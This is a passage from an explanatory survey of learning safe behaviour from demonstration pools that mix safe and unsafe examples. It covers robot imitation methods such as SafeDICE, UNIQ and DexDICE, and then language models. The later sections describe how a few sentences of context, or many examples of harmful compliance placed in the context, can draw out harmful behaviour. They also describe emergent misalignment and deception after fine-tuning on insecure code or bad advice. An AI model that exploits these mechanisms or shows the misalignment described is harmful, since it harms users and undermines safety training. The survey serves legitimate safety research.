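| Half | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The paper reports a fivefold increase in safety. By its own figures, though, the variant passed on an unsafe model's answer about twice as often as the other method, because it always answered. Among the answers each method gave, a larger share came from safe models under the variant (83% against 72% in the first setting). Which method is better depends on how much of a problem stopping is. A chatbot that refuses 72% of requests is useless, but a delivery robot that stops and calls someone may be acceptable.

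### Learners that stop or ask for help

Other researchers have built abstention into the learning process. The three methods below have guarantees, but these only compare the learner with its expert, so the expert must already be trustworthy. None of the methods solves the problem of a mixed pool on its own.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that considers many possible models of one demonstrator. It updates their probabilities as it watches and keeps a set of the most probable models. A model belongs to this set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The learner's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any model in the set gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator with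 the remaining probability.

Consensus sampling with $s=1$ and $R=1$ uses the same formula, but with different experts in place of different theories about one expert. With the robot's ten clones, it would take the long way with probability 0.05 and the shortcut with probability 0.01, and ask for help at 94% of junctions. The models in the learner of Cohen and colleagues converge as data arrive, so it needs to ask less and less. Let $\theta_t$ be the chance of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $w$ the probability that the learner gave to the true model at the start. Then

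$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\le B,\qquad B=\frac{|A|\,(24/w+12)}{\alpha^{3}}.$$

The true model also stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, an event that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the learner. If the event has a tiny probability $p$ of happening within $t$ steps when the demonstrator acts, its probability when the learner acts is at most roughly

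$$\frac{t^2B}{(\ln 1/p)^3}.$$

These bounds are far too loose to certify a real system. With two actions, $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, $B$ is about 5 × 10¹¹. The last bound is then uninformative, even for a single step, unless $p$ is below about $e^{-8000}$. In a small simulation, the learner did much better than the bounds guarantee. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, considering about half a million models, and asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. No client left in 20 runs.

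All of this assumes a single demonstrator whose true policy is among the models. If a randomly chosen driver answered each of the robot's questions, the demonstrator would in effect be a mixture of all ten drivers, and the robot would learn to take the shortcut 30% of the time. The guarantee would not prevent this, because it protects only against events that are rare under the demonstrator.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a change of environment, such as a car that learned on dry roads and now drives in snow. The learner has full demonstrations from the old environment, but only the sequence of states from the expert's runs in the new one. It finds the policies that fit all the old demonstrations, then picks one to follow and a few others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

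A few validators are enough because of a symmetry argument. If someone draws $K+1$ policies at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use. The chance that one particular policy disagrees before all the other $K$ is therefore at most $1/(K+1)$. With $n$ trajectories from each environment and a set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, two quantities are at most of order

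$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. One is the chance of stopping in the old environment. The other is the extra cost, compared with the expert, that the learner incurs in the new environment before it stops, as a fraction of the largest possible cost. Longer episodes do not worsen the bound except through that largest cost. Goel and colleagues also tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander, with 30 trajectories from each environment and three validators. It rarely handed over control in calm conditions, but did so reliably after they added wind.

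The first step fails on the robot's pool because no deterministic policy fits both the long way and the shortcut at the same junction. A second version allows random policies, but its target would then be the same mixture that plain cloning learns. The method is more useful once someone has identified the careful drivers. Their trips include no records from the second alley, which only shortcut drivers enter, so policies that fit those trips could choose different actions there. The robot would then stop, whereas a clone of those trips would have to guess.

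*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies mistakes that nobody can undo. In one example, a learner chooses between two actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. Without other information it can only guess, so the paper lets the learner ask a mentor. The learner first works out its default action, then finds the most similar state in which the mentor has recommended that action. If that state is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor what to do. The proof assumes that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one.

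Over $T$ steps, with $n$ numbers describing each state, both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The share of steps with a question therefore shrinks to zero, and a companion bound shows that the total extra risk of catastrophe does too. Progress is slow unless states are very simple. Over a million steps, the formula gives questions on 10% of steps with two numbers per state, and on 53% with ten.

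The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' paper does not have to be the best possible driver, but the learner is only as safe as the mentor. If the mentor takes shortcuts, a robot that copies them has no regret. The proof also requires a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same state, which ten drivers taking turns would not do. If even one of them answered with a shortcut at a junction, the shortcut would count as familiar there, and the robot could take it without asking. A developer would have to choose a careful driver as the mentor, but the unlabelled pool does not show which drivers are careful.

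## What a small number of safety labels adds

Suppose the delivery company's incident reports identify 12 of the robot's 100 trips as ending in a collision. The shortcut drivers made all 12, and their other 18 trips are still in the pool, unlabeled. Deleting the 12 trips before cloning lowers the clone's average from 0.15 collisions per trip to 0.10, but the clone still takes the shortcut at 20% of junctions. The 12 trips also show how the unsafe drivers behave, so a learner can use them to give less weight to the other 18.

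Labels like these often come from existing records. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of recordings from crashed cars and toxic messages that chatbot users reported.

### Subtracting unsafe behaviour from the pool

Positive-unlabelled learning works with labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. "Positive" means the labelled class, which here is the unsafe one. With $\varepsilon$ for the unsafe share, the pool's visitation distribution is

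$$d_{\text{pool}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,d_{\text{safe}}+\varepsilon\,d_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

The learner can estimate $d_{\text{pool}}$ from the pool and $d_{\text{unsafe}}$ from the labelled trips. If it also knows $\varepsilon$, it can solve for the part it wants:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_{\text{pool}}-\varepsilon\,d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

At each of the robot's junctions, 30% of the recorded choices are shortcuts, and the labelled trips contain only shortcuts. Subtracting the labelled behaviour with a weight of 30% therefore leaves no shortcuts. If the developer believes the unsafe share is 20% and subtracts only that much, (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 12.5% of the remaining choices are still shortcuts.

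| Assumed unsafe share | Shortcuts left | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| 30% (correct) | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | −17% | impossible |

A random check of 30 trips could put the share as low as 16%, which would leave 17% shortcuts. An overestimate would at least be detectable here, because it would produce a negative frequency, which is impossible.

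Subtraction does not depend on a safe majority. If six of the ten drivers took shortcuts, removing 60% would again leave no shortcuts. Subtraction also works at the junction where the careful drivers split over four safe routes. In the alley with 30 fast passes and 14 slow ones, it leaves only the slow ones. In the second alley, which no careful driver enters, it leaves nothing, so the robot has no safe example to copy there.

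The labelled trips must be representative of the unsafe trips in the pool. Suppose 15% of the pool's choices are shortcuts and 15% are some other violation, but the labelled choices are 80% shortcuts and 20% the other violation. Once the learner has subtracted all the shortcuts, it has removed only a quarter of the other violation, which then makes up 14% of the remaining choices.

### SafeDICE estimates the unsafe share

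SafeDICE trains a policy whose visitation distribution is as close as possible to the result of the subtraction:

$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(d_\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{d_{\text{pool}}-\hat\varepsilon\,d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\hat\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \hat\varepsilon=\min_{s,a}\frac{d_{\text{pool}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ is the largest share that the learner can subtract without making any frequency negative. For the robot it is 0.3, which is correct. Training has four steps:

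1. Train a classifier to distinguish labelled unsafe steps from steps in the pool.
2. Convert the classifier's outputs into the ratio $d_{\text{pool}}/d_{\text{unsafe}}$, and take the smallest value in the pool as $\hat\varepsilon$.
3. Find a weight for every recorded step, so that the weighted pool matches the estimated safe behaviour and some policy could actually produce it.
4. Clone the pool with those weights.

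The estimate is exact if unsafe experts do at least one thing that safe experts never do, and too high otherwise. In the earlier example of inconsistent drivers, careful drivers take the shortcut at 10% of junctions and unsafe drivers at 90%. There, $\hat\varepsilon$ is 38% instead of 30%, and the subtraction removes every shortcut, including those of the careful drivers. Removing those shortcuts is an improvement, but the same overestimate could remove hard braking if unsafe drivers brake hard much more often than careful ones.

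Jang and colleagues bound this error, measured as the total variation distance between the true and estimated safe distributions. They state that it is at most $m/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the smallest ratio of $d_{\text{safe}}$ to $d_{\text{unsafe}}$. Their proof has a sign error, and the correct bound is $m$, which is close to $m/(1+m)$ when $m$ is small.

In practice, the larger risk is probably that the estimate is too low. The classifier's outputs are noisy, and the method uses the most extreme one. If the classifier assigns just one step in the pool a 95% probability of being unsafe, $\hat\varepsilon$ falls to about 5%. The subtraction then leaves 26% shortcuts, barely fewer than in the pool.

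The five test tasks used 10 to 80 labelled trajectories and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled ones. The figures are averages over five training runs with 500 test episodes each.

| Task | Labelled trajectories | Cost, clone of the pool | Cost, SafeDICE | Cost, safe demonstrations | Violating episodes, clone | Violating episodes, SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 184 | 155 | 72 | 48% | 34% |
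| Walker | 10 | 152 | 69 | 56 | 22% | 0% |
| Quadruped | 50 | 178 | 148 | 97 | 38% | 24% |
| Goal | 50 | 51 | 39 | 14 | 38% | 21% |
| Button | 50 | 98 | 71 | 12 | 49% | 30% |

SafeDICE had a lower average cost than cloning in every task. On Walker it closed 87% of the cost gap between the clone and the safe demonstrations, but in the other tasks it closed only 26% to 37%. Reward stayed within about two points of the clone's on a 100-point scale, except on Button, where it fell from 89 to 71. The safe demonstrations for that task also earned much less reward than the unsafe ones.

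On Walker, SafeDICE outperformed the other methods with as few as five labelled trajectories, and with pools that were 80% unsafe trajectories. Its lead widened as the number of labels fell. In a small grid world, it avoided unsafe routes completely even when the labelled demonstrations used those routes in different proportions from the pool, which is better than one would expect from the subtraction formula alone.

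### UNIQ moves away from the unsafe demonstrations

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, use the same kind of data but a different objective. Instead of matching an estimate of safe behaviour, their method makes the policy as different as possible from the labelled unsafe behaviour:

$$\min_{\pi}\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{unsafe}}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r).$$

Here $r$ is a learned reward, which training lowers on unsafe demonstrations and raises on the policy's own behaviour. $H(\pi)$ favours policies that keep some randomness, and $\psi$ penalises extreme rewards. The policy and the reward are trained towards the same goal, whereas GAIL trains the policy and the classifier against each other.

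The method first trains two networks and uses the ratio of their outputs to estimate how much more often each step occurs in the unsafe data than in the pool. This ratio lets it estimate averages over the small labelled set from the large pool. It then learns $Q(s,a)$, a score for the invented reward from an action and the steps after it. Finally, it clones the pool, giving more weight to actions that score high for their state.

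The quality of the pool affects the outcome, although Hoang and colleagues say that in theory it does not. Their claim holds for $Q$ but not for the cloning step, which multiplies each action's frequency in the pool by its weight. If the long way has 20 times the weight of the shortcut, the robot takes the shortcut at 2% of junctions when 30% of the pool is unsafe and at 17% when 80% is. In a button-pressing task, UNIQ's measured cost also varied with the pool, from 12 to 56 across three pools with different numbers of safe trajectories.

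The next table gives results for pools of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories.

| Task | Cost, clone | Cost, SafeDICE | Cost, UNIQ | Reward, clone | Reward, SafeDICE | Reward, UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 49 | 47 | 27 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Car robot, Goal | 52 | 51 | 31 | 34.1 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| Point robot, Button | 119 | 115 | 19 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Car robot, Button | 191 | 198 | 66 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 5.1 |

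UNIQ reduced cost by 40% to 84% compared with cloning, but it also reduced reward, by 14% to 18% in the Goal tasks and 65% to 76% in the Button tasks. Hoang and colleagues attribute the larger loss in the Button tasks to the data, since avoiding the unsafe demonstrations leaves few ways to earn a high reward. When they increased the number of labelled trajectories from 25 to 500, the cost of every method generally fell. UNIQ benefited most, and its cost fell below that of a clone trained only on safe demonstrations. On two tasks with running robots, five labelled trajectories were enough for UNIQ to achieve a lower cost than SafeDICE.

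An unsafe trajectory usually also contains good behaviour, which Hoang and colleagues list as an open problem for UNIQ. Subtraction handles this automatically, because if all ten drivers stop for pedestrians, removing 30% of that behaviour and rescaling leaves it unchanged. SafeMIL (Burnwal and colleagues, 2025) learns a cost for each state and action through multiple-instance learning, which infers labels for single items from labels on whole groups. If each of the robot's trips also had 45 routine decisions, they would appear in labelled and unlabelled trips alike, so only the shortcuts would help predict the label. The learned cost then steers the policy away from the risky steps rather than from everything in an unsafe trip.

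### Why the results for SafeDICE disagree

In Jang and colleagues' tests, SafeDICE's cost was 23% lower than the clone's on Goal and 28% lower on Button. Hoang and colleagues used the same two kinds of task, with three pools for each. SafeDICE's cost was 12% to 28% below the clone's with the easiest pool, but within about 4% of it with the other two, including the pool that was 80% unsafe. Each group trained its own experts and built its own pools, and each found its own method safest.

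A large unsafe share may explain part of the difference. Underestimating $\varepsilon$ by ten percentage points leaves 12.5% unsafe behaviour when the true share is 30%, but 33% when it is 80%. The unsafe share cannot be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE did well on Walker with an 80% unsafe pool.

Seo and colleagues tested SafeDICE on 38 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, and it exceeded the cost limit on 20. They attribute this to labelled unsafe demonstrations that covered too little of the unsafe behaviour. However, they list its training data as unsafe and high-reward demonstrations, without the unlabelled pool that Jang and colleagues designed it to use. In many of these tasks, most high-reward trajectories are unsafe, so this was a harder problem than the original one.

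### Collecting safe and fast demonstrations separately

Seo and colleagues' own method, DexDICE, uses labels for two qualities. One small set of demonstrations is safe but possibly slow, and another is high-performing but possibly unsafe. The unlabelled pool supplies further examples of how actions change the state. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{fast}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_{\text{safe}}).$$

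The support of a distribution, written supp, is the set of state-action pairs that it ever reaches. The policy copies the fast experts as closely as it can while staying within the state-action pairs that the safe experts have reached, no matter how often they reached them. For example, if the safe experts drive at full speed on an open road only one time in ten, the policy may still do so every time.

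DexDICE trains one classifier to distinguish safe demonstrations from the pool and another to distinguish fast ones from the pool. The first estimates $d_{\text{safe}}/d_{\text{pool}}$ for each step. The unsafe share of the pool affects the scale of the comparison between safe and unsafe behaviour but not the ranking of the steps, so the method needs only a cut-off. It sets the cut-off to reject about a fraction $\kappa$ of the steps in the safe demonstrations, then weights and clones the pool as SafeDICE does.

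The choice of $\kappa$ can determine whether the robot is safe. The original careful and fast drivers never make the same choice at a junction, so no policy could both satisfy the constraint and resemble the fast drivers there. The inconsistent drivers' choices do overlap. Shortcuts make up 10% of the careful drivers' choices and 34% of the pool's, a ratio of 0.29, compared with 1.36 for the long way. With $\kappa=0.01$, both routes pass the cut-off, and the robot copies the fast drivers and averages 0.45 collisions per trip. With $\kappa=0.2$, shortcuts fail the cut-off and the robot never takes one. Seo and colleagues used 0.01 in simulation and 0.2 on their real robot.

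Their theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an ideal policy confined to the accepted steps never enters the unsafe region. It assumes that every step in the safe demonstrations is harmless and that the classifier's error is small everywhere. It also requires

$$\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent steps from the safe experts and $\kappa_0$ is the share of their steps that the classifier could easily confuse with unsafe ones. Even if $\kappa_0$ is zero, a $\kappa$ of 0.01 at 95% confidence needs about 18,400 independent steps. Ten trajectories would supply that many only if each had over 1,800 steps and consecutive steps were independent, which they are not. A $\kappa$ of 0.2 needs only 47.

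The benchmark also breaks the first assumption. Its "safe" trajectories could have a total cost of up to 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so some of their steps were violations.

The theorem also does not cover the trained policy, which draws its actions from a normal distribution, so some can fall outside any cut-off. Across six tasks, an average of 14.9% of its steps fell outside the accepted set, ranging from 3% to 38%. A filter that moved each proposed action towards the accepted set reduced this average to 0.9%, lowered the average cost from 0.45 to 0.36 of the limit, and cut reward by about 4%.

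DexDICE needed ten safe and ten high-reward trajectories per task, and it stayed within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. An earlier method, DemoDICE, modified to keep the policy close to the safe demonstrations, did so on 32. DexDICE earned more reward, though, with group averages of 0.37, 0.59 and 0.50, compared with 0.27, 0.46 and 0.33 for the modified DemoDICE. DexDICE performed poorly when Seo and colleagues gave it only two safe trajectories, too few to show what the safe experts do.

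The real robot had to drive past two obstacles to a goal. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials and never came too close to an obstacle. Another DemoDICE variant that also used the pool was slightly faster, but it reached the goal in eight trials and spent 0.7% of its time too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the steps that passed the safety cut-off succeeded in six trials and spent 6.4% of its time too close. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and the difference between ten and eight successes could easily be chance.

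### Comparing trips in pairs

A reviewer may find it easier to say which of two trips was safer than to judge one alone. Suppose the reviewer sees random pairs from the robot's pool, always picks a careful trip over an unsafe one, and guesses when both are of the same kind. The chosen trip is unsafe only if both are, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A clone trained on the chosen trips therefore averages 0.045 collisions per trip, less than a third of the original rate.

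The remaining unsafe behaviour can also be subtracted if the developer knows the safe share $\alpha$. With $d_+$ for the chosen trips and $d_-$ for the rejected ones,

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{(1+\alpha)\,d_+-(1-\alpha)\,d_-}{2\alpha}.$$

For the robot, 9% of the chosen trips and 51% of the rejected ones are unsafe, so using the correct $\alpha$ of 0.7 removes all the shortcuts. If the developer assumes $\alpha$ is 0.8, shortcuts make up 3.75% of the resulting trips. The same mistake leaves 12.5% when the learner subtracts labelled unsafe trips instead, so comparisons are less sensitive to errors in $\alpha$.

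Letting the reviewer answer "no clear difference" removes the need to know the unsafe share beforehand. Every trip the reviewer chooses is then safe. The reviewer gives a clear answer for 42% of pairs, so the unsafe share is either 30% or 70%, and the reviewer's choices show which.

Comparisons are much less useful when researchers assume them instead of collecting them. Jang and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues each tested a preference method that assumed every unlabelled trajectory was better than every labelled unsafe one. Many unlabelled trajectories were also unsafe, so many of these comparisons were wrong or meaningless. On Cartpole, the preference method that Jang and colleagues tested had a cost of 230, compared with 184 for plain cloning. The one that Hoang and colleagues tested had a higher cost than cloning in all four tasks with the 80% unsafe pool.

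### How many trips to inspect and test

With driver numbers, the developer can inspect far fewer trips. If each driver is consistently safe or unsafe, inspecting one trip from each of the ten drivers is enough to label all 100. Without driver numbers, the developer has to inspect all 100 trips, unless the learner first sorts them into groups and a reviewer checks one from each.

In those ten inspections, the reviewer has to check the route as well as the outcome. A reviewer who learns only whether each trip ended in a collision would identify all three shortcut drivers 7% of the time (0.41³) and miss all three 21% of the time (0.59³).

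Inconsistent drivers need more inspections. If a driver took shortcuts on one of ten trips, a single random inspection would miss it 90% of the time. Five inspections would miss it half the time, and reaching 95% confidence of finding it would require checking all ten.

Labels on demonstrations also don't show what mistakes the trained policy will make, so the developer has to test the policy too. If a policy collides on 1% of trips, the chance of 299 independent trips without a collision is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Completing 299 trips without a collision therefore puts the collision rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If one collision occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 473 trips. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trips without a collision, and no number of trips can show that it is zero.

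These figures apply only if the test trips resemble the robot's real work. A test on dry roads is weak evidence of how the robot will drive on ice, and repeating one route 299 times doesn't give 299 independent trips. Testing a bad policy on real streets is also dangerous. A clone of the whole pool would have about 45 collisions in 299 trips, so a developer would want a simulator or a person ready to take over.

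### Tuning with costs the learner never sees

Researchers hide the true cost from the learner during training but can still use it to choose settings. Jang and colleagues did this for two of the methods they compared with SafeDICE, trying eight values of a key setting and keeping the one that performed best. This gave those two methods an advantage over SafeDICE, which sets its main parameter automatically, so it strengthens the case for SafeDICE. It also means that the two methods' published costs are lower than a user without cost data should expect. One of the two adapts positive-unlabelled learning to this problem, and its results on Walker varied greatly with the assumed share of unsafe demonstrations.

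DexDICE's results show how much such tuning can matter. With $\kappa$ fixed at 0.01, it stayed within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks. When Seo and colleagues instead picked the best of six values for each task after the fact, using the true reward and cost, it stayed within the limit on 36. A company with an unlabelled pool would not have the information needed to make that choice.

The company could get that information by testing, but trying six settings with 299 trips each takes 1,794 trips. If all six resulting policies had a true collision rate of 1%, there would be a 26% chance that at least one completed its test without a collision. The company would therefore need another 299 trips to test the policy it chose, and could not use those trips to choose a different policy.

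## Language models trained on unlabelled text and agent records

A language model's training text is a pool of demonstrations much like the robot's, but it comes from far more people. Some of these authors are careful and some are malicious, and most of the text has no label showing which kind wrote it.

### Next-word prediction as imitation

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, is behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training minimises the same loss as for the robot's clone. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the result as a mixture of the text's sources:

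$$P(\text{text})=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{text}).$$

Source $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the pool and writes a given text with probability $P_i$. Like the history-reading robot, the model gives more weight to the sources likely to have written the text's opening, so it continues a medical textbook as a textbook and an angry forum thread in the same angry tone.

Fine-tuning on agent records is even closer to the robot's case. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, and its records list what it observed and which commands it gave. Developers often use distillation, in which they train a student model to predict the commands in a teacher model's records.

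The comparison with the robot fails in some ways. Text often describes behaviour without being an example of it, as when a novelist writes about a crime. The context also often reveals what kind of author wrote the text, which gives the model some of the information that a label would. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on selected conversations, then usually apply preference optimisation, which trains it towards the answers that people or other models judged better. This feedback contains safety information that the pool lacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one teacher for safety and another for capability, then combining their behaviour.

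### When context brings back a rare component

Later training may make harmful behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf and colleagues study this case by sorting the sources into a harmful component $P_-$ with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

A context $s$ multiplies the odds of the harmful component by $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$, just as each shortcut by an inconsistent driver multiplied the odds of the unsafe type by nine. At that rate, even if only one trip in a million were unsafe, six shortcuts in a row would raise the probability of the unsafe type to 35%, and a seventh to 83%.

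The theorem assumes that every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The harmful component's average score must be at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any context. The two components must also remain distinguishable. On text drawn from the harmful component, the logarithm of the ratio between the two components' probabilities for the next sentence must average more than $\beta$, however long the text already is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, then for any $\varepsilon>0$ some context of about

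$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making harmful behaviour much rarer gives little protection. A thousandfold reduction in $\alpha$ adds $6.9/\beta$ sentences, or 1.4 if $\beta$ is 5. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which puts the harmful weight below one in 60 million. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. In a test, the behaviour of a chat version of Llama 2 changed after about three sentences.

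Choosing the best of $n$ answers adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. A conversation takes more text because the model's own well-behaved replies raise the weight of the good component. This is another case of the effect Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model's own actions count as evidence.

The mixture is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be split into two components. The conditions on the harmful component are much stronger. It has to behave badly after every possible context, including polite ones, and few human authors do that. Even a fraudster, for example, writes plenty of ordinary emails. Standard language models assign every sentence a nonzero probability, but this doesn't mean they contain a component that meets these conditions.

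The experiments don't settle the matter. Nobody knows how to extract a model's harmful component, so Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one, and conjecture that later training makes harmful behaviour rarer but easier to bring back. The theorem applies only to the model itself, not to a separate system that checks its output.

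### Mixed examples in the context

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested whether four safety-trained models would comply with a new harmful request after seeing examples of an assistant complying with both harmless and harmful requests. Each context contained 4 to 128 examples, and the tests used 1,404 new harmful requests in total.

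Compliance generally rose with the harmful fraction of the examples in three models but stayed low in the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. When harmless examples were added and the number of harmful ones was kept fixed, compliance fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, did not change significantly in OLMo-3.1-32B, and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B.

OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of training. In the version with only supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. After preference optimisation, this effect was no longer detectable. Preference optimisation can therefore change how a model responds to a mixed context, and a formula based only on the pool's sources does not capture this change.

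Reordering the examples also changed compliance by about 13 to 35 percentage points in the three susceptible models. If each example were independent evidence about which component to copy, the order would make no difference, so the two-component mixture is at best a rough description of these models. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a model would learn from a mixed training set, because Dai and Patel put the examples in the context rather than training on them.

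### Varying the share of harmful training data

Training on a mixed set can have effects that the averaging formula does not predict. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines as an increase in misaligned behaviour, outside the subject of the fine-tuning data, that is not just a loss of ability. The equivalent for the robot would be learning to take shortcuts at junctions and then also speeding through car parks, where no driver had ever sped.

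*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that narrow harmful training strengthens a bad one because this makes the harmful examples easier to predict. They suggest this character then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

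Three groups varied the share of harmful examples in a mixed set. Wang and colleagues kept the size of the set fixed at 6,000 examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical advice to a standard instruction-following data set.

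| Experiment | Model | Harmful examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Mild misalignment at a 75% share |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Misalignment at a 25% share |
| Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary questions | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Under 0.4% of answers misaligned at shares up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code-like format | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 22.3% misaligned at a 20% share, 25.0% at 90% |
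| Hu and colleagues, honesty | Qwen2.5-7B | Bad medical advice | Honesty score down 25% at a 1% share |
| Hu and colleagues, deception | Llama-3.1-8B | Bad medical advice | No clear rise until a 30% share, then lower at 50% |

These results give no single threshold. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code, the threshold depends on the prompt. When the prompt requested a format resembling the code data, Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment with only a 5% share of insecure code. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with 31.2% of answers misaligned at a 20% share and 43.3% at 90%.

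The share of the code that was insecure probably matters more than insecure code's share of the whole pool. In these mixtures, the ordinary conversations contained little code, so almost all the code was insecure whatever the overall share. A code-like context therefore indicated the harmful source, much as the alley indicated the shortcut drivers. In another experiment with such a cue, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but on three questions that mentioned the sea or fishing, between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The averaging formula predicts poisonous fish recipes, but not bad advice on other topics related to the sea.

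The figures for deception are less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B's deception rate was 25.7% after training on ordinary data alone, 21.1% when 5% of the data was harmful, 30.6% when 30% was harmful, and 26.7% when half was harmful. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, which would give each rate a standard error of about three percentage points. The apparent threshold at 30% could easily be due to chance.

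In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets with 10% to 90% correct answers in four subjects and concluded that at least half the data must be correct. However, the paper's results section describes the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant, while its conclusion reports a dramatic loss of performance and safety at 10%. Because of this contradiction, the paper gives little support for any particular limit.

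The kind of harmful data also matters. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports broad misalignment of 21.7% after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after dangerous sports advice, even though the sports advice was the most explicitly harmful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) similarly found that the subject of the harmful data mattered far more than whether the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations.

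Training a model only on harmless examples can still make it less safe. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless coding records raised its success on ordinary tasks by 33%, but also raised the success rate of harmful requests by 28% and reduced refusals by 17%.

Standard tests can miss the early effects of harmful data. When only 5% of the data was harmful, Wang and colleagues found that the pattern linked to bad characters became more active, but they measured 0% misalignment in the model's answers. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. After Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 harmless conversations, their models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the context resembled code.

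### Copying safe behaviour on new tasks

An agent usually has to perform tasks that are not in its training records. The shortcut drivers' rule of taking the quickest way is easy to apply in a new town, but the careful drivers' choices depend on which streets are dangerous there, and the old log doesn't show that.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, tested whether safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks. They trained one learner to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate a teacher that did the same tasks but ignored safety. They measured how far each learner's actions were from its teacher's, on training tasks and on new ones.

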